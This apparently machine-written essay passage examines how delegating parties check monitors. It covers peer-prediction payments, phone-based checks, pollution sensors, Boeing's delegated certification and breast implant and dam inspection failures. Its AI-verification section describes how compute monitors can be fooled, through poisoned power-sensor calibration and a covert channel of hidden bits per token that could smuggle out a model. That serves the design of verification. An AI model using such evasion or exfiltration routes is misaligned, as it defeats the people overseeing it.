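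Changing the payments would not solve this. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that with two monitors, one task and two possible findings, there is always an uninformative equilibrium in which the monitors are paid more than they would be for reporting truthfully.

The regulator also has to know how often violations occur and how often inspectors find them. If the inspectors in the example actually detect only 30% of violations, an inspector earns $144 more by staying home and reporting "clean" than by working, even if the other inspector is honest.

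Factories can also bribe inspectors. An inspector who has found a violation gives up $3,800 on average by hiding it, so a larger bribe will persuade them to hide it. Miller and colleagues suggest scaling up the payments to outweigh such conflicts of interest. But if the inspector believes the factory has already bribed the other one, reporting the violation pays nothing and hiding it pays $1,000, so the factory doesn't need to bribe the second inspector.

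### Making laziness pay less

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a remedy for monitors who perform several similar tasks. The remedy is to reward agreement about the same task and penalise agreement about different tasks.

Suppose both inspectors visit factory A, one also visits B, and the other also visits C. Neither knows which factory they share. Each earns $12,000 if their reports on A match, and loses $12,000 if the report on B matches the report on C. If both always report "clean", the bonus and the penalty cancel out. If both work honestly, their reports on A match 90.4% of the time, while the reports on B and C match by coincidence 85.3% of the time. That difference earns each inspector $614 on average, slightly more than the $600 cost of two visits.

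More generally, honest monitors earn the bonus multiplied by

Σ [P(both find i at the same site) − P(i)²],

where the sum runs over every possible finding i. With more than two possible findings, some different answers may go together, such as "minor fault" and "serious fault". Shnayder and colleagues therefore count any two positively correlated findings as agreement. Their method works with as few as two monitors and three tasks if the regulator knows which findings are correlated. Otherwise, it needs many tasks to estimate this from the reports.

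The tasks have to look alike before anyone inspects them. If half the factories have a bad reputation, both inspectors can report violations at those factories and "clean" at the rest. Their reports on A will always match, while those on B and C will match only half the time, so each earns $6,000 without inspecting anything. Inspectors who can talk to each other could do the same without relying on reputations, by agreeing to report a violation wherever the street number is even. Shnayder and colleagues note a proposal to counter such coordination by checking a random fraction of reports against the truth, but this again requires a backcheck.

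The monitors' errors also have to be independent. Two inspectors who learned from the same faulty manual will overlook the same cracks, and comparing their reports will not reveal the error.

Miller and colleagues suggest choosing which reports to compare only after all the monitors have reported, which makes side deals harder to arrange. With three or more monitors, the regulator can also take each monitor's payment out of another's, so they cannot all earn more by colluding. But they could still all save the cost of the visits by agreeing not to make them.

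### Experiments with people

The theory shows that honesty can be an equilibrium, but people may not choose it. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited about 2,000 online workers to play a game in which each player secretly received one of two kinds of sweet from the same house and reported which kind it was. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. Players could not talk, but they saw a summary of one another's earlier reports.

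One version paid an average of $0.91 per round if everyone reported honestly and $1.50 if everyone claimed to have M&M's. By the end, everyone in about 46% of groups was claiming M&M's regardless of what they had received, and no more than 5% of groups had settled on honest reporting. Keeping monitors from communicating may therefore not be enough if they can learn from past reports.

Another version discouraged lazy agreement by paying $0.15 when everyone gave the same answer and an average of $0.50 when everyone was honest. Fewer than 2% of groups settled on giving the same answer, but none settled on honesty. Players who received a flat $0.90 and played alone were much more honest, and two-thirds of them told the truth in every round.

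The experiment shows that removing the reward for lazy agreement may not be enough to produce honest reports. The result does not mean that regulators should pay inspectors a flat fee, because the players could see their sweets and report them honestly without any effort, whereas an inspector has to visit the factory. A regulator could also change the pairs of inspectors often and keep past reports private.

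Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 such schemes and found limited and generally weak evidence that they work. Two trials, one of students grading each other's work and one of online workers reporting data about themselves, found small but statistically significant improvements.

Karger and colleagues found a larger effect in a study that Lehmann also describes. They gave forecasting questions to 1,284 people and paid some of them for predicting the answers of a separate panel of expert forecasters. This group was more accurate than people paid a flat fee and about as accurate as people paid according to the true outcome. However, the experts were also paid for accuracy, so the group's answers were compared with a trustworthy source. A regulator with a small panel of reliable inspectors could copy this design, but comparing two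 inspectors of unknown quality is harder.

In several other experiments, researchers told participants that honesty would maximise their pay without explaining the formula. In one, people asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while people making real donations gave 44%. The hypothetical figure fell to 47% among those told that honesty paid best. Lehmann points out that such experiments test the reassurance rather than the payment scheme. Professional monitors would probably be harder to reassure because they have more money at stake and more time to study the rules.

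Lehmann advises against these schemes wherever the delegating party can verify reports. If the payment is large enough, even a small chance of verification can make honesty a monitor's best strategy whatever the others do. For the Gujarat auditors, a few backchecks would be safer than any comparison of their reports with each other.

### Complaints and routine inspections

Sometimes the people affected by a violation can report it themselves. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways the US Congress can oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to discover problems and complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that fire alarms are often more efficient, so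 a Congress that rarely patrols is not necessarily neglecting oversight.

Fire-alarm monitoring works only if the people affected notice the harm, know where to complain and expect a response. Diners notice food poisoning, but people living near a factory may not notice a slow leak into the groundwater. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how complaints can reveal little. India's subsidised food programme serves hundreds of millions of people, and about 32% of the food does not reach them, yet the government registered only 8,292 complaints about it between 2012 and 2016.

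Complaint counts can also make the better of two districts look worse. Suppose officials in one district fail 1,000 people, of whom 1% complain, and officials in another fail 200 people, of whom 10% complain. The better district produces 20 complaints and the worse one only 10.

### Phoning the farmers

A delegating party can avoid this bias by choosing whom to ask. Muralidharan and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Telangana, which in May 2018 began handing out cheques worth about $900 million to 5.7 million farmers. Local agricultural officers organised the distribution. The researchers randomly selected 122 of the 498 officers. The state's agriculture commissioner told these officers in advance that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers and report the results to the officers and their supervisors. The other officers heard nothing about the calls.

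The researchers measured the effect with bank records of cashed cheques, so the result does not depend on what farmers said on the phone. The share of farmers who received their money before the monsoon, when they needed it for seeds and fertiliser, rose by 2.4 percentage points from 69%. The share who ever received it rose by 1.3 points from 83%, so 7.8% fewer farmers never received their money. The calls cost 3.6 cents for each additional dollar delivered.

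The improvement came before any officer saw a report, since about 95% of the cheques that farmers eventually cashed had been cashed by then. Officers apparently worked harder because they expected someone to check, though no bonus or penalty depended on the results. Only about 61% of farmers had a listed phone number, but the researchers found no sign that officers neglected those without one.

The call centre interviewed 22,127 farmers, just under half of those it tried to reach. Their answers matched the bank records 88.6% of the time. Muralidharan and colleagues consider this accurate enough to identify officers who need prompting, but not to discipline anyone without several rounds of data.

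The conditions were favourable because farmers knew whether they had received a cheque and had little reason to lie about it, and the state government wanted the programme to succeed before an election. A food regulator could similarly phone factory workers to ask whether the inspector opened the cold store, but workers depend on the factory for their jobs, and the manager may guess who talked.

### How a prompt response can silence informants

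Suppose the regulator raids a factory whenever a worker reports a violation, and never otherwise. A raid then proves that a worker reported one. If only one worker knew about the violation, the manager can threaten to dismiss that worker if a raid happens. The worker keeps quiet, no raid happens, and the manager never has to carry out the threat. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this "silent corruption", and the regulator may mistake the lack of complaints for good behaviour.

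Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, show that the regulator must make its response less informative about whether a worker reported. It can do this by raiding some factories without a report and leaving some reports unanswered. Suppose that each period it raids 20% of the factories that nobody has reported. A manager who keeps a threat to fire the worker after any raid must then fire a silent worker in a fifth of periods. If replacing the worker costs $30,000, the threat costs an average of $6,000 per period. Intimidation no longer pays if the violation saves the factory less than that.

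Routine inspections can therefore make complaints more useful by helping to hide whether anyone complained. But the regulator then uses some of its raids on factories with no complaint against them, and it may delay acting on a true complaint, which is hard to defend if the violation is dangerous.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise regulators to first get people to complain, then increase enforcement without making an intervention stronger evidence that someone complained. For example, a regulator could start by raiding 10% of reported factories and 2% of the others, then move to 50% and 10%. A reported factory is five times as likely to be raided as an unreported one in both cases, so the manager can infer no more from a raid than before. The argument is theoretical, and a worker may reasonably doubt that a manager will think this carefully before retaliating.

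Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, show that waiting for a second complaint can fail to protect informants and the accused when the punishment is severe. A manager who expects to be ruined by two accusations may mistreat one worker but avoid mistreating another. The victim then has reason to doubt that anyone else will come forward, and may stay silent. Comparing reports normally helps because people who observe the same misconduct tend to report the same thing, but here one worker's mistreatment makes another's less likely. In the model, reports can become almost uninformative and abuse common. One remedy is to reduce the punishment.

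## Using instruments instead of the monitor's word

All the methods so far depend on somebody's report. The regulator could instead put a sensor in the food factory's cold store to record the temperature every minute and send it straight to the regulator's office. Nobody can bribe the sensor, just as nobody can bribe the tyre-slashing device in Hurwicz's car park.

The regulator still has to trust several people. Whoever installs the sensor could hang it beside the cooling fan, and whoever calibrates it could set it two degrees too low. Someone at the factory could unplug it on hot days, and someone at the regulator has to act when the store gets too warm. Seals and cryptographic records can show that nobody altered the readings later, but they can't show that the sensor was measuring the right air.

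### The same sensors without the local officials

China's central government promotes city officials partly for cutting pollution, and for years it relied on those same officials to report pollution levels. From 2012 it automated the monitoring stations, which then sent their readings to the central government in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reports from 654 stations just before and just after each city switched. Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) jumped by 35%.

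In a 2020 draft, Greenstone and colleagues give that percentage relative to the average after automation, so the old reports had left out roughly a third of the pollution. Satellite measurements of haze did not jump on the same dates, which suggests the air had not suddenly become dirtier. Of the 74 cities the researchers could assess individually, 33 had clearly underreported. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to underreport more.

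The stations measured PM10 with the same equipment before and after the switch. The gain came from how the readings reached the central government. Before the switch, local officials could leave out the dirtiest hours or write down a lower number, and nobody validated what they submitted. The new system automatically compared readings from nearby stations, and it required 324 days of data for an annual PM10 average instead of 60, so officials could omit far fewer bad days.

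But city governments still operated the stations, and some began to interfere with the air reaching the sensors instead of the data. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes officials spraying water near sensors and, in the city of Xi'an, stuffing cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government therefore handed the stations to six private firms. It chose and paid the firms itself, and spread each firm's work over several provinces to keep the firms from growing close to local officials.

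The cities found that they could still influence the firms by giving them other work. The chance that a city had awarded a contract to the firm in question was 12.5% before the reform, and it rose by 16.6 percentage points once that firm ran the city's stations. After such contracts, the stations reported less pollution but satellites detected no change, and officials penalised fewer factories for air pollution within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid 65–130% of the reform's improvement in these cities. The extra contracts came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted.

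The estimate is rough because the cities chose when to award these contracts and satellite data are less precise than readings from a working ground station. But the study shows how the repeat-business problem can return even when the delegating party selects and pays the monitor. The central government could have barred the firms from other work in the cities they monitored, but Fisman and colleagues suggest that this might have discouraged firms from bidding.

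### Readings at predictable times

A sensor can be accurate whenever it runs and still produce a misleading average. Between 2001 and 2013, 42% of US regulators' particulate monitors took a reading only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency published the dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to estimate pollution on the other five days.

Around sites that were monitored only on some days, pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared after a period of clean air. There was no gap at sites with daily monitoring, and it vanished at the other sites once the monitor was retired. Local governments appear to have contributed to the gap, since they were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks residents to pollute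 less, on a monitored day.

Daily monitoring would have removed the opportunity, but it cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day. Monitoring on random dates would cost less than daily monitoring, but it would work only if the people who change the filters did not share the dates.

The operator of an instrument may be able to switch it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 US pollution monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. If the delegating party ignores missing readings, the operator has a reason to switch the instrument off.

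### Cameras for teachers and time clocks for nurses

Two programmes in the Indian district of Udaipur used similar instruments with very different results. The charity Seva Mandir ran village schools with one teacher each, and in 2003 its teachers were absent 44% of the time. Seva Mandir gave cameras with tamper-proof date stamps to 57 randomly chosen schools, while 56 others continued without them. A pupil photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day. The day counted if the photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children.

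*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) compared teachers who had cameras to record their attendance with teachers who did not. Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month plus 50 for each day with valid photographs beyond the tenth, while the others earned a flat 1,000. In unannounced visits over 30 months, teachers with cameras were absent 21% of the time, compared with 42% for the others. After a year, pupils of the teachers with cameras scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests. Teachers rarely cheated the camera by leaving between photographs. Of the 1,337 days with both photographs and a visit, 4% had valid photographs but a teacher who was missing in the middle of the day.

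The pay seems to have mattered as well as the camera. Teachers who had missed too many days to earn a bonus one month came to work more often as soon as the next month began, although the photographs continued throughout.

In 2006 Seva Mandir and the government tried something similar with nurses at public health centres. Each nurse had to stamp a register fixed to the wall three times a day, using a locked, password-protected machine. The health administration promised to dock the pay of nurses who were absent on more than half the monitored days, and to suspend them if this happened in a second month.

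*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) reports that, at centres with one nurse, 59% of monitored nurses were present during the first six months of unannounced visits, compared with 30% of the others. Over the next eight months, 43% of each group were present. Instead of a rise in absence, the official records showed more "exempt days" for meetings and fieldwork, and more days when the time-stamping machine was broken. Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp, and could delay getting a replacement by staying away from the centre.

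The machines recorded time as reliably as the cameras did, but Seva Mandir had no power over the nurses' pay. It sent the records to the health administration, which faced pressure from the nurses to drop the scheme. Local supervisors could approve exempt days, and their superiors did not stop the increase in these days despite receiving graphs that showed it. In the schools, Seva Mandir wanted the teachers to attend, paid them itself and calculated their wages by a fixed formula.

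Job security may also explain some of the difference, since the teachers worked on short contracts and many of the nurses had permanent posts. But attendance also fell back among monitored nurses on yearly contracts. *Deal with the Devil* describes a similar failure in an Indian state that introduced biometric attendance records at its health centres. The government had started the reform itself, yet officials at every level were reluctant to use the data against absent staff because they feared discord.

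Some of these loopholes are easy to close. In September 2007 the nurses' programme began requiring them to take a broken machine to a nearby office and collect it within three days. A delegating party can also reject an excuse that only the monitored party's supervisor has approved. Neither rule helps if the people who set the penalties don't want to impose them.

### When both sides must trust the same device

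In the cases so far, the delegating party could choose the instrument. Two rival states that monitor each other under a treaty have a harder problem, because each suspects any device the other supplies.

When a state agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads, foreign inspectors may want to confirm that a closed container holds one. A radiation detector could confirm this, but the full reading would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design. An *information barrier* processes the reading inside a sealed box that shows only a green or a red light. The state must be sure that the box does not store or transmit the secret reading, and the inspectors must be sure that it does not show green for an empty container.

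The two sides can agree on a simple design and examine every component together. They can also test the box on objects whose contents both know. But a hidden switch might leave the box working properly in the tests and then turn the light green during the real inspection.

Random choice makes such a switch risky. The host builds ten identical boxes, and the inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one box, there is a 90% chance that the inspectors take it apart. If the host has rigged two or more, the inspectors always take at least one apart. The host keeps the used box, since it may still contain the secret reading. Both sides have to guard the chosen box so that nobody swaps it.

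This procedure assumes that dismantling a box would reveal the tampering, which is doubtful for advanced computer chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to verify chips, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could, for example, alter the chemical doping of the silicon.

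### Verifying agreements on AI computing

Developers train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips, so several proposed treaties would limit or supervise how states use those chips. Diplomacy is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the US and China discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Researchers from both countries are nevertheless working together on verification. For example, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) study the possibilities and limits of cooperation.

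*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The verifying state has to check that the other side's declared computing follows the rules, and that the other side has no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. Each of the main technical methods does part of this.

| Method | What it would show | Readiness in late 2026 | What it leaves to people |
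|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept by the chips | What each chip ran | Some security features are common, but rival states could not yet rely on them | Checking that the chips are genuine, and replacing insecure ones |
| Network taps | Whether data on the tapped wires match declared work | Detailed design, no hardware demonstration | Making sure that data cannot leave by another route |
| Power sensors | Whether a chip's activity resembles declared work | Tested on a single chip | Supervising calibration and investigating alarms |
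| Re-running samples of training | Whether a declared training run happened as described | Tested on models of up to 2 billion parameters | Finding training that nobody declared |
| Replaying outputs | Whether the declared model produced an output | Exact under tightly controlled conditions | Deciding whether the model is acceptable |

Re-running works like a backcheck. *SciCheck* (2026) proposes a version for scientific results in which the developer divides a training run into short segments and saves the model's state at the start and end of each. The developer then publishes a *hash* of these records, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered them. After the hash is published, a random draw decides which segments the verifier will repeat, so the developer cannot prepare just those.

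As with faked inspection files, about 60 random checks will probably expose a run in which 5% of the segments are false, however long the run is. Rarer misreporting takes more checks to detect. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a verifier needs 3,200 checks for a 96% chance of catching misreporting in 0.1% of records.

Repeating a calculation exactly is difficult because AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how the work is arranged. *OVIG* (2026) therefore accepts small differences, within a limit set by experiment. Mathematical proofs that a computation was correct would avoid the problem, but they still require too much computation for routine training of large models. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduce the verifier's work by combining quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional replays. They tested this on language models of 100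 million to 2 billion parameters. None of these methods would reveal a second training run that the developer did not disclose.

Power sensors might let the delegating party check AI workloads without relying on the monitor's word. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded its current while it was doing permitted work, such as answering queries. A program then flagged any current that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

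Calibration is the weak point, because the operator can secretly train a model while the inspectors record what permitted work looks like. Adding 18 contaminated five-second samples to 340 clean ones made the monitor miss one disguised training run completely, without raising extra false alarms that might have warned the inspectors. A planted violation would not have revealed the problem either, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training.

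Honest mistakes can be just as damaging. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings that defined normal work but included it in the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all 188 episodes. A planted violation would have exposed this fault, since the monitor caught only 0.17% of undisguised training. The experiment used a small model and an operator who did not adapt to the detector, so a determined state would probably be harder to catch.

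Network taps avoid the need for a processor that both states trust. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, devices on every wire into and out of a data centre hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of the same light, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaving. When the equipment needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side controls the result.

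The verifier can later pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The operator takes the data to a secure facility and reruns the declared model on the recorded inputs to show that it produces the recorded outputs. A match shows the verifier which model gave an answer without revealing the model itself.

The taps cannot stop hidden computing inside the data centre, but they make it harder to get the results out. Small rounding differences still leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token (a word or part of one). A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could in the worst case leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Requiring the operator to log exactly how it arranged each calculation could close most of this gap. Inspectors would still have to look for radio transmitters and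 other routes around the taps.

Instruments attached to known chips also cannot find unknown ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other controls do if dangerous systems come to need fewer chips. Seven of the eight treaty proposals they compare include on-site inspectors.

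Baker and colleagues would add protected whistleblowing, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. It will probably be possible to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that it may be very difficult to build methods that withstand highly capable AI systems working for the other side.

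One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires owners to switch off their chips if the verifying body cannot be confident that the chips are doing only permitted work. Inspectors or approved instruments must then confirm that the chips stay off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what a running chip is computing, but the state loses the use of its chips even if it was obeying the rules.

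## Industrial inspection delegated to companies and private certifiers

Governments rarely have enough engineers to inspect every aircraft design, medical implant and dam, so they often rely on inspectors whom the manufacturer or owner pays. This arrangement failed badly at Boeing, at a French maker of breast implants and at a Brazilian iron ore mine. In Bangladesh, clothing brands and trade unions tried a very different arrangement after a factory building collapsed.

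### Boeing employees as the regulator's representatives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new US airliner design. For more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of this work. These authorized representatives check designs and test results on the FAA's behalf, but the manufacturer pays and supervises them.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents an 18-month investigation of this system by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Under the older rules, each representative dealt directly with a contact at the FAA. In 2005, the FAA created a programme that let Boeing appoint and manage its own representatives, about 1,500 of them, and put Boeing managers between them and the FAA's engineers. The FAA then had far fewer enquiries to handle, but it also heard less from the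 people who knew the aircraft best.

A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives once expected to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. That expectation worked like a bond, though perhaps a weak one, because the FAA seldom removed a representative and in one case took more than three years to do so.

When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX in 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to the company. By November 2016, four months before the aircraft's approval, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91. According to an international review, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, about one for every 60 representatives, and only six were senior.

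The FAA was supposed to keep responsibility for new and safety-critical designs, but it delegated the safety documents for MCAS. This new software relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

Boeing's representatives knew about several of the problems with MCAS. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Several representatives knew this, but none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it. In 2016 another representative asked whether MCAS could activate repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the question, decided that the software violated no requirement and made minor adjustments, but the FAA never heard about the concern.

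In Boeing's November 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Only about 520 people responded, and those under pressure may have been more likely to respond, or less likely because they were afraid. But even if no one outside the survey had felt pressure, about 200 people had, or one in seven of all representatives. Boeing's chief executive later told Congress that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report pressure, but many of them may still have been afraid to report it.

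Some representatives also had conflicting duties. A whistleblower report by the Senate Commerce Committee describes an engineer who had to prepare engines to pass their tests and also conduct those tests on the FAA's behalf.

More direct contact with the FAA might not have been enough. The FAA's own test pilots knew in 2016 that Boeing had redesigned MCAS but did not tell the colleagues who set pilot training requirements or those who oversaw Boeing. On other safety questions, senior FAA managers overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour. Most of the FAA learned how MCAS worked only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 passengers and crew.

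In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to approve each representative directly and to appoint safety advisers who stay in contact with them (AVweb, *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*). The law also banned undue pressure on representatives and repealed parts of a 2018 law that had required the FAA to make full use of delegation (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). An expert panel that the 2020 law required made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, and the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) accepts them all. However, Boeing still employs the representatives and decides their pay and promotion.

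### Handing the final check back to Boeing

Someone must certify that each finished aircraft is safe to fly, separately from approving its design. The FAA took this task back from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not refitted four bolts. The FAA had certified that aircraft itself without catching the defect. An inspector at the end of the production line could hardly have noticed it, because the cabin wall covered the place where the bolts should have been.

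In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing certify some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, with the company and the regulator taking alternate weeks. According to the FAA (2026), production quality findings over the next eight months were comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates, and Boeing has certified all new aircraft of both models since 20 July 2026.

Alternating weeks between FAA and Boeing inspectors is a better test than most regulators run before they delegate, because both groups saw aircraft from the same factories in the same months. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so they had a strong reason to be careful. Equal results are reassuring only if the FAA's inspectors find most defects, and the missing bolts give some reason to doubt that. The FAA could have made the test more informative by planting minor, harmless defects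 on a few aircraft and counting how many each group found.

The comparison also provides little evidence about design approval, where the oversight of MCAS failed. The FAA renewed Boeing's wider authority for three years in May 2025. In November 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general announced an audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to airliners.de's German-language article *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

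### PIP's implants and the announced visits

Boeing's representatives knew about problems they did not report, whereas the certifier of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) apparently never found the problem there. EU law required breast implant makers to have their quality systems approved by a "notified body", a private certifier that the manufacturer chose and paid. PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland.

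TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It did not examine the company's business records or have any implants tested. PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, and its staff hid the material before the inspectors came.

If PIP could always hide the evidence before an announced visit, eighty such visits would have been no better than eight. If an unannounced visit had a 30% chance of finding the unapproved silicone, eight would have found it with a probability of 1 − 0.7^8, or 94%. Checking PIP's records might have exposed this even on announced visits, because the company was buying too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold.

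The French medical regulator discovered the fraud in 2010, when it inspected the factory after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had hers removed and sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany because PIP was insolvent (Scottish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*).

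The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body had to do. In February 2017, the court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records, but had to act once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court confirmed that a notified body's role is to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from it (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

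This rule gives a certifier a reason not to open the purchase records. If it finds a discrepancy in them, it has to investigate further, which it might otherwise never have to do, and it may lose the client.

Damages could counteract this incentive, but the courts took years to decide whether TÜV Rheinland owed any. A commercial court in Toulon held the company liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, while German courts had so far rejected such claims, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. A French appeal court reversed the Toulon judgment in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned that reversal in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but held in another case in 2020 that patients could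 in principle recover damages from a certifier.

To be deterred by the eventual penalty, a certifier deciding in 2000 how thoroughly to inspect PIP would have had to foresee a fraud, its discovery ten years later and another decade of litigation. A penalty this remote probably had little influence on how anyone planned inspections.

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies, the certifiers that manufacturers still choose and pay, to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples. If each visit has a 30% chance of finding a hidden fraud, the two visits required in ten years have only a 51% chance of finding it, so the tests and records are also important.

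### The stability declaration at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019 a mining-waste dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho in south-eastern Brazil and killed 270 people. Brazilian law required mine owners to file regular declarations, signed by an engineer, that each dam was stable, and the owners hired the outside engineers who assessed the dams. The national mining agency had about 35 inspectors for some 790 mining dams, so it depended on these declarations for most of them.

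The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German company separate from TÜV Rheinland, signed declarations for the dam in June and September 2018. Its engineers had calculated a *factor of safety*, which is the dam's strength divided by the load on it. A dam with a factor of 1 is about to fail. For failure in which wet waste suddenly behaves like a liquid, they calculated a factor of 1.09. Experts advising Vale had recommended a minimum of 1.3 for this case, but TÜV SÜD's engineers justified a lower threshold of 1.05, and the dam passed.

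In an internal email in May 2018, one engineer doubted that the dam would pass and thought that, strictly speaking, they could not sign. The emails also show that the engineers expected Vale to press them to sign. One of them later told police that when a Vale manager asked whether the firm would sign, he took the question as a threat to its contract.

TÜV SÜD's engineers had reason to worry about losing the work. Prosecutors allege that another engineering firm, Potamos, had earlier calculated a safety factor of 1.06 and declined to treat the dam as stable, and that Vale then gave the job to TÜV SÜD. If so, Vale was looking for a lenient monitor, as in the inspection-firm example, and the engineers had just seen it replace a firm that would not treat the dam as stable. Their firm also sold Vale other consulting services and could have lost that business too.

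The engineers had already found the narrow margin, so a better assessment of the dam would not have solved this problem. The agency needed to see the number and the argument over the threshold, but a declaration of stability contains only the conclusion that the dam is stable. The agency also concluded in November 2019 that Vale had failed to report warning signs at the dam, so even a regulator that read every filing would have had incomplete information.

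In January 2020, state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD, and charged both companies with environmental crimes. The defendants deny wrongdoing. The case later moved to the federal courts, where it had to start again in 2023. Six years after the collapse, no criminal court had convicted anyone. Victims and the municipality of Brumadinho have brought civil claims against TÜV SÜD in Munich. Vale agreed in 2021 to pay about 37.7 billion reais ($7 billion) in compensation and repairs.

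Brazil responded mainly by changing what inspectors had to monitor. It banned dams of this design, which builders raise in stages on top of the waste itself, and ordered owners to dismantle the existing ones. Anyone can check whether a dam still exists, but judging its stability takes an expert. Dismantling them has taken much longer than the original deadlines allowed, and people living below the remaining dams still depend on engineers' assessments.

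### The Bangladesh Accord

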